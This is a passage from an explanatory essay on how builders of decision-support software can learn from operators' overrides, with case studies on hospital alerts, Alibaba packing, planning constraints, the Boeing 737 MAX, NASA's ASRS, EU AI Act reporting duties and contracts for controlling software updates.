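The first three remedies help the system meet the tracking condition, which requires it to respond to the human reasons that matter. A new weight needs the port's approval because it changes what the port is trying to achieve. The builder can calculate that the planner treats an hour's delay as equal to 1.5 crane moves, but the planner's manager may have to pay for the moves.

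The reasons for some overrides fit more than one row. Doctors at the Boston hospitals complained about reminders to test patients' blood for cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, when the patients were only using it as eye drops. This must have looked like a fault to the doctors, but the reminder was working as designed. The rule had no input for how the patient took the drug, so the hospital group added one.

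A warning can give correct information at the wrong time. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors most often overrode it because they planned to repeat the measurement (283 of 742 overrides). Delaying the warning until the second reading would have spared many of these doctors an interruption.

Mayo Clinic found that one of its warnings was going to the wrong people. The warning appeared when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, and overrides of it rose sharply in April 2023. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. They found no error in the software and no recent change to it. But the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against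 COVID-19, and the warning, originally intended for infection-control staff, was going to bedside nurses, who thought it was outside their job. The team recommended sending it only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them.

Changing the software would do little to prevent some overrides. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* reviews research on automated medicine cabinets, which nurses can override to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. It links frequent overrides to queues at the cabinet, unclear rules and poor training. A hospital could fix the queues by buying a second cabinet.

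The simplest remedy is to remove unhelpful warnings. According to *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, one hospital asked its physicians which warnings caused the most trouble and then dropped two types that did little for patient safety. But builders can't remove a warning tied to regulation or compliance just because nurses find it annoying, and such warnings caused about half of the interruptions that Al Wahsh and colleagues examined.

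### Checking the reason against the record

A stated reason may be wrong even if the override was right. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 allergy warnings at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. The most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 43%, while under 1% of overrides carried the reason "Allergy information not correct". Anyone relying on these reasons would conclude that the allergy data was accurate.

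The hospital's records of drugs given to patients suggested a different explanation. In 70% of cases, the patient had taken the same drug before, and in 52% they had taken it after the allergy was recorded. The software probably lacked data on whether the patient had already tolerated the drug. Physicians also told the researchers informally that they often expected a false warning and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

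Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the warnings. That goes further than their evidence, because they assumed that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it. A doctor who overrides every warning out of habit will give some patients a drug that harms them. Before suppressing any warnings, the hospital should check what happened to the patients after their earlier doses.

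The software could go further and correct the allergy record itself. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) treats permission to do this as a question of governance as much as technology. Caution is warranted because an incorrect deletion could remove every later warning about that drug, which is worse than annoying a doctor once with an incorrect warning.

At the port, the builder should check the facts first. If the planner says Crane 5 was broken, the maintenance record or the crane's own data can usually confirm it. If the crane was working, the reason is still useful, because it may mean the status board was wrong. The builder can then look at what happened to the ship, bearing in mind that nights with overrides differ from other nights.

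One report is enough for a builder to fix a fault that they can reproduce. To set a new weight, builders need many decisions, preferably by several planners, because a single decision may reflect one person's mood or one unusual ship.

### Testing and releasing the change

A builder can use the saved records to run the changed software on past nights. Suppose the builder tests a higher weight on delay using 300 nights that played no part in setting the weight, and the recommended plan changes on 40 of them. On 12 of those nights the planner had overridden the old plan, and the new plan matches her choice on ten, which is encouraging. On the other 28 she had accepted the old plan. The builder and the port need to review those 28 nights, because the new weight may have made acceptable plans worse.

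A replay shows what the software would have recommended, but not how those plans would have turned out. If the change is low-risk, the port can then use the new version on randomly chosen nights and compare delays, crane moves and overrides with those on the remaining nights. It should keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

Vanderbilt has a process like this, called Clickbusters, for its warnings. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes its ten steps, which include reviewing the data and the clinical evidence, discussing possible improvements with the people affected, making the change in a test environment and evaluating it. Liu and colleagues report that the programme cut unnecessary warnings by 15%, but that this kind of manual review takes a lot of work.

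Later changes to a system can undo a repair. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that warnings often broke when hospitals updated their medical codes, upgraded their software or moved rules from one computing environment to another. The builder should therefore keep each repaired case as a permanent test and run it after every update, for example to check that the software still avoids a berth marked as closed.

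The planner has to know about the change, or she may correct the same problem twice. Suppose she has always added an hour to one shipping line's arrival times because its ships run late. If the builder adds that hour to the software and doesn't tell her, the port will plan for a two-hour delay. A short message explaining what changed and which override prompted it would prevent this. It would also give her a reason to explain her next override properly, because she would see that the last one led to a change. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) found that people who had overseen an AI grading system wanted to contribute meaningfully to the process.

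### Boxes at Alibaba

An early field test of a system redesigned around overrides took place in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Software told packing workers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to fill each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Sun and colleagues found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

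The researchers identified two types of deviation. In "information deviations", the worker knew something the software didn't and had a better solution. In "complexity deviations", the worker was unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items fit in only one awkward arrangement.

The redesigned software used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the new software could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

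The faster packing matters more than the fall in overrides, because software can always reduce overrides by recommending whatever people were going to do anyway. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns managers against relying on a single override rate. Giving all of the targeted packages more room would probably waste some cardboard, though, since workers using the old software did not move about 70% of them to a larger box.

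Sun and colleagues' software predicted what workers would do without collecting their reasons. That is reasonable for packing boxes, where a wrong guess wastes a little cardboard and both types of deviation slow the work down. At a port, it would be a mistake to treat a planner who avoids broken fenders the same as one who avoids a complicated plan.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* later generalised this idea into a mathematical framework for making recommendations that people will follow only some of the time. Suppose the best plan saves 10 hours if the planner follows every step but loses 5 if she changes one, and she changes one 40% of the time. On average it saves 4 hours (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5), so a simpler plan that always saves 6 is the better recommendation.

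Builders might want to look for missing inputs before replacing people's choices, as a more recent field experiment suggests. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive cases chosen by a manager or by an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower for analysts whose cases were chosen by the algorithm. The managers may have used information that the algorithm lacked. The experiment compared managers with an existing algorithm, so it can't show whether adding that information would have closed the gap.

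### Learning the wrong lesson

A system that learns from overrides will learn from bad ones too. If the planner often gives one shipping line a better berth because its agent keeps ringing her, a model fitted to a year of her decisions could learn to give that line's ships priority. It would then do so on every shift, including those of planners who never gave in to the agent. The favouritism would also be harder to notice, because it would no longer appear in the log as an override.

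The builder could test whether a shipping line's name affects its berth by rerunning past cases with the names swapped. If the berths change, the port should be able to point to a contract or policy that justifies the difference.

Copying people's overrides is particularly risky if most of the overrides are poor. Software trained to imitate the judges in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues would have learned mostly noise and bias, along with a little private information from the few judges who outperformed the algorithm.

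Learning only from overrides that turned out well is of limited help, because many of them may be lucky guesses. If planners make 200 overrides, 40 might be based on private information and all turn out well, while the other 160 are guesses, half of which turn out well by luck. Two-thirds of the 120 successful overrides would then be guesses. The builder can't tell these guesses from the informed overrides by outcome alone, but can do so by asking planners for reasons that can be checked.

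A change can also remove the evidence needed to correct it. If the software stops recommending Berth 2 for large ships, planners no longer have that recommendation to override, and the log will never show whether the berth would have been fine. Where it is safe, the port should occasionally assign a large ship to Berth 2 again to check.

### Constraints that outlive their cause

A constraint added for a good reason can outlast that reason. *The Fifth Column* (DeJans, 2026) describes this at a large, unnamed manufacturer, where dozens of planners used spreadsheets to decide what to build, where and with which suppliers. DeJans watched one planner spend 45 minutes making a plan meet a supplier's minimum order. The agreement that set the minimum had expired two quarters earlier, but the planner had been caught out once before and did not want it to happen again. DeJans calls such rules "ghost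 constraints".

When one team replaced planners' spreadsheets with an optimiser, the planners agreed to use it as long as it respected all their existing rules. Some of these rules contradicted each other. One planner needed at least 600 units of a product, another said no product could exceed 40% of the plant's output, and a third said the plant could make only 1,000 units. The last two rules together limited each product to 400 units, so no plan could satisfy all three. Planners had previously worked around such conflicts by quietly adjusting a forecast or pressing a supplier.

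The optimiser could identify the smallest group of rules that could not all hold at once, in this case three. Removing any one of them would have solved the problem, so the planners had to discuss which one they could relax. The planner who wanted 600 units eventually said that some customers might be able to wait until the following month.

The team also let the optimiser break a rule by an amount s, at a penalty of p × s, where p reflected the rule's importance. Planners could then see how much each rule cost. One procurement manager discovered that a minimum purchase agreed three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars in every planning cycle, and removed it the same afternoon.

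Some of the planners' habits were worth keeping. The first version of the optimiser maximised profit, and its plans moved production sharply up and down from month to month. The planners had always smoothed out these swings by hand, but they thought of this as common sense and had never stated it as a goal. The team made steady production a second objective, so that the optimiser looked for the steadiest plan among those with nearly the highest profit.

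DeJans reports that over two years the new process produced more than 40,000 extra units a year and nearly $400 million in additional profit. There was no comparison group, and he helped build the system, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from removing old constraints. The examples are more informative than these figures because in each one a planner changed a rule after seeing its effect.

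A port can make old constraints easier to find by recording who asked for each one, why, and when to review it. If the builder closes Berth 2 to large ships because of the fenders, the builder should link the closure to the repair order. The software can also calculate how much delay the closure adds by planning each night with and without it. If total delay is 9 hours with the closure and 6 without it, the closure adds 3 hours that night.

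Temporary exceptions can have an end date from the start. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests letting doctors silence a repeated warning about a painkiller for a year. The warning then doesn't interrupt the doctor at every repeat prescription, but it returns after the year in case the patient's circumstances have changed.

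Safety limits need more care, because the disruption they cause is easier to measure than the accidents they prevent. A maximum wind speed for berthing may stop ships from berthing for several hours a month and prevent one accident in ten years. When such a limit comes up for review, the software should keep applying it until the responsible engineer has decided whether the danger still exists.

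## How can builders stay in contact with operators without taking control from them?

A wind limit that no longer serves a purpose stays in the software until somebody tells the builder. The planners and tug crews who berth ships in that wind are the most likely to know, but the builder's engineers may work in another country. The builder needs the port's logs, which the port could send each week, but they leave out much of what happens on a night shift.

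### What the log leaves out

Suppose the software never sends a ship that sits deeper than 12 metres to Berth 2. The late ship sits at 11 metres, but the planner doesn't trust the fenders and has no time to explain an override, so she enters its draught as 13. The software recommends Berth 5 and she accepts. The log records that she accepted the recommendation, so the builder may count the night as a success. The log also contains a false draught, which somebody may later use to decide whether the ship can leave at low tide.

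Records of overrides don't show the ones that operators wanted to make but were afraid to. In the Polish job centres where managers banned overrides, advisers who disagreed with the algorithm would have produced the same records as advisers who agreed with it. A builder who sees that planners accept 99% of the software's recommendations can't tell whether they trust the software or fear their manager.

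Builders can also easily miss changes in the operation itself. The surge in overrides at Mayo Clinic, for example, followed a change in the mask rules, not the software. Similarly, if a port changed its tug crews' hours, the builder would see planners delaying more ships and might wrongly conclude that they now care less about punctuality.

Logs that people write by hand have the same weakness, as one airline crew showed the night before a fatal crash.

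### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and push it down again after the pilots had corrected it.

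Boeing didn't tell pilots that MCAS existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and how references to the system were removed from material for pilots. Boeing was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and a prominent new system might have put that at risk. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

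Airlines also thought they had an alert that would appear when the two sensors disagreed, but on most MAX aircraft it didn't work because Boeing's software had wrongly tied it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, scheduled a fix for 2020, and told the airlines only after the first crash.

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

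The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. The captain of the earlier flight could have reported using the switches, but he did not know the name of the system he had overridden and had no reason to think it would act again.

Pilots learned about MCAS only gradually after the crash. Boeing's first bulletin, and an emergency order from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the next day, described the switches without naming MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

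On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The pilots had used the switches to cut power to the stabiliser, but at that speed they could not move it by hand, and they seem to have turned the power back on. By then Boeing had told pilots what to do, but few of them had practised it under realistic conditions.

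Regulators grounded the aircraft that month. When the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. It acted only once each time the angle became too steep, and pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The disagreement alert worked on every aircraft, and pilots had to train for MCAS malfunctions in a simulator. According to Good Morning America, airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU had joined regulators in London that September to review Boeing's proposed training.

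According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, names a "culture of concealment" at Boeing as one cause of the crashes. Boeing replied that it had learned "many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). If pilots had known about MCAS, the captain who landed in Jakarta would have known what to report. Pilots could also have asked about the system's reliance on a single sensor before the aircraft carried passengers, though better contact would not have made that reliance safe.

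### Engineers on site and joint reviews

An engineer who sat beside the planner for a few nights would probably notice her typing in a false draught. The best time to start this contact is before the software can optimise. INFORMS's *Optimization engagement baseline* (2011), an article by the consultant Maurice Schlumberger, recommends that builders first deliver a version that doesn't optimise. Planners make their plans by hand on the new screen, while the software checks each plan against the rules and calculates its cost. If the software rejects a plan that works in practice, the engineers have found a mistake in their rules before the optimiser can act on it.

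Schlumberger estimates, from experience rather than a trial, that this first version can cut planning effort by up to half and deliver 15% to 30% of the project's total benefit. He also gives a political reason for involving planners early. Planners who feel threatened can nearly always find some part of the new system that does worse than they do, and the project may fail if they go looking for it.

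An engineer on site can also take control by accident. If the planner starts asking the engineer which berth to choose, the builder is in effect making decisions on the night shift. The port could avoid this by letting visiting engineers watch and ask questions but not enter commands, and by sending any advice about a live plan through the shift manager.

Joint reviews take less time than visits. Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme already brings together the people who maintain hospital warnings and those who receive them. At the port, planners and the builder could spend half an hour a week reviewing ten plans that the planners overrode and ten that they accepted. The accepted plans matter because they may include some that a planner disliked but didn't dare to change. The planners' manager should probably stay away from that part of the meeting.

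The builder should also announce every update in advance, even if no override prompted it. A short message is enough for planners, while the port's engineers need the full list of changes. If the builder sends everyone a 40-item list each month, the planner is unlikely to read the one item that affects Berth 2.

### Reports without punishment

None of this helps much if planners expect to be punished for what they admit. Aviation dealt with this problem after a crash in 1974. As NASA (2021) recounts, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an air traffic controller and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. The pilots told their airline, but it had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew had the same misunderstanding and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

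The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in the programme's first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union argued that the FAA, which can suspend a pilot's licence, should not receive the reports. NASA therefore began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. The FAA helps to pay for it and promises limited immunity, but NASA receives the reports.

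According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule will not face a fine or suspension if they report it to NASA within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation took place. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, stops the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except reports of accidents or crimes.

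Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may call the reporter to clarify something. NASA then removes all identifying details, returns the slip with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and eventually destroys the original. When the system had received a million reports, its director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. She also said the reports had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential tasks during critical stages such as take-off and landing.

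By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act, but it publishes some of the replies. Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. An FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and gave a date for correcting them. Charlotte's airport concluded that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. A builder could answer port planners the same way, by saying what it will change and when, or why it thinks the software isn't at fault.

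Once NASA has removed the reporter's name, it can't send that person an answer. A port could avoid this problem by giving each report a number, so a planner could look up the reply without identifying herself.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, surely because the pandemic kept aircraft on the ground. The number may also rise because people have become more willing to write reports, so a builder shouldn't promise customers that it will fall.

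Confidential reporting systems such as ASRS are also slow, so they are better suited to lasting problems than to urgent faults. Even if Indonesia had run an identical system, a report from the Lion Air captain would probably have reached an analyst only after the crash the next morning. The next crew and the maintenance team need to hear about an urgent fault directly.

Copying ASRS at a single port would be difficult, because everyone knows who was planning berths on a given night. An industry association could instead collect reports from many ports, remove identifying details and pass the reports to the builder. It would also notice when planners at five ports had started entering false draughts.

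### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some contact compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires builders to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as they are in use. Builders must follow a written plan and, where relevant, examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Customers may supply the data, and their own duty to monitor the system includes informing the builder where relevant.

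The rules are stricter after a "serious incident". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists what counts: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission text requires a customer that identifies such an incident to immediately tell the builder first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

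Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the builder must report an incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the builder or the customer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The builder can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

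The builder must also investigate and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Otherwise, a builder that can update software overnight might erase the fault that caused an accident. The rule need not delay a repair for long, since the builder can save a copy of the faulty version and notify the authorities the same day.

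These duties begin only after serious harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, although the EU's voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models does. If the damaged fenders hold, the port may have no incident to report, even though the next ship could break them. Under ASRS, by contrast, pilots should report near misses.

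Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes that one system causes one incident. At a port, berth software and truck-booking software might keep reacting to each other's changes until the gates jam every afternoon, even though neither is faulty. The monitoring duty in Article 72 could reveal this, but it is less clear that anyone would have to report it.

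It is also unclear what these articles require today. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment postponed the Act's main high-risk rules but left Articles 72 and 73 to start in August 2026. Because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, the articles probably have little practical effect until December 2027. Even then, they probably won't cover berth planning. A port that wants its builder to report faults found at other ports should therefore put that in the contract.

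### When the builder can change the system

The connection a builder uses to monitor and repair a system can also allow the builder to restrict the system or switch it off. A port may have authority over every berth but lose control if the builder can remove a function overnight. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had a legal dispute over this concern.

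The department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

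The department argues that a supplier should not be able to decide which lawful military tasks its software will perform, because the supplier might change the software while the military is relying on it. Anthropic replies that the law is aimed at hostile foreign actors and that the department gave it no chance to respond before the designation. It also says the designation was retaliation for its public statements about AI safety.

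The department used two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that the law did not cover a company enforcing its contractual limits in good faith, and that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits this description. In a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges wrote that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition depended on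 what the company did, not why.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It has said that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling remained in force while the request was pending.

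The view that operators should hold control supports the department's wish not to depend on software that somebody else can change during an operation. But it doesn't require a builder to supply software for every lawful purpose, and a customer who knows a product's limits in advance can buy another one. The two uses in dispute would also affect people outside the department, so its rights as a customer don't determine whether those uses are acceptable. The courts have ruled on the narrower question of what the procurement laws allow.

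The dispute gives a port reason to find out in advance how long it would take to replace its software. The department allowed itself 180 days, but a port whose planners no longer make plans by hand might struggle to operate for even one night without it.

### Keeping control of updates

The simplest safeguard is to require the port's consent before an update takes effect. This gives the port time to test the new version, but leaves the old faults in place while it does so. Let p be the chance that an update contains a serious new fault, c the chance that the port's test would catch it, and L the loss it would otherwise cause. If the existing fault costs r per day and testing takes d days, waiting is worthwhile when

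p × c × L > r × d

Suppose one update in 20 has a new fault that would cost $200,000, and a 14-day test catches half of these faults. The test then saves an average of $5,000 per update. If the update fixes a nuisance that costs $100 a day, the delay costs $1,400 and the port should test first. But suppose the update fixes a fault that causes a $100,000 accident once in 2,000 berth decisions. At 50 decisions a day, that fault costs an average of $2,500 a day, so a 14-day delay would cost $35,000, more than the test saves. A one-day test would cost $2,500 and break even if it caught one new fault in four.

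The port and the builder could agree on a long test for routine changes and a short one for safety fixes. The builder will be tempted to call every update a safety fix, so it should have to name the fault and show how the update removes it. If the port still refuses the update, it should record its reasons, because a builder's liability depends partly on its ability to supply updates, and without a record the two will argue later about who left the fault in place.

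If the port has the right to return to the previous version, a bad update does less harm, so the port can accept updates sooner. But going back also restores any faults the update fixed, including security holes. And if customers can stay on old versions indefinitely, fixes take longer to reach everyone. If a builder needs two days to adapt and test a fix for each version, the last customer gets it after two days if everyone uses the same version, but after ten if they use five. The contract could let the port go back one version for 90 days, which should be long enough to repair the new one.

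The contract can also limit when the builder may restrict or switch off the software. A 30-day notice period would protect the port from a sudden change in the builder's policies or a dispute over a bill. But if it also applied to dangerous faults, the fault in the example above would cost $75,000 before the builder could disable the function. A better term would require notice for commercial and policy changes but let the builder warn of danger immediately. Somebody at the port should then stop the function, because the builder can't see whether a ship is halfway into its berth. The port therefore needs someone on every shift who can receive the warning and act on it.

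The most expensive safeguard is being able to run the software without the builder. The port could keep a working copy on its own computers and have a third party hold the source code and release it if the builder goes bankrupt or withdraws. The builder can't switch off a copy it has no connection to, but that copy also receives no repairs until somebody installs them. The port would need engineers who understand the code, and it would stop hearing about faults that other ports had found.

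Planning by hand is a cheaper fallback and doesn't delay fixes. Planners could do it for one quiet night a month, which would also keep up the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. They would probably work more slowly and produce somewhat worse plans. But the port would at least learn how many ships it can handle that way, and so whether it could safely refuse an update if the builder threatened to withdraw the software.
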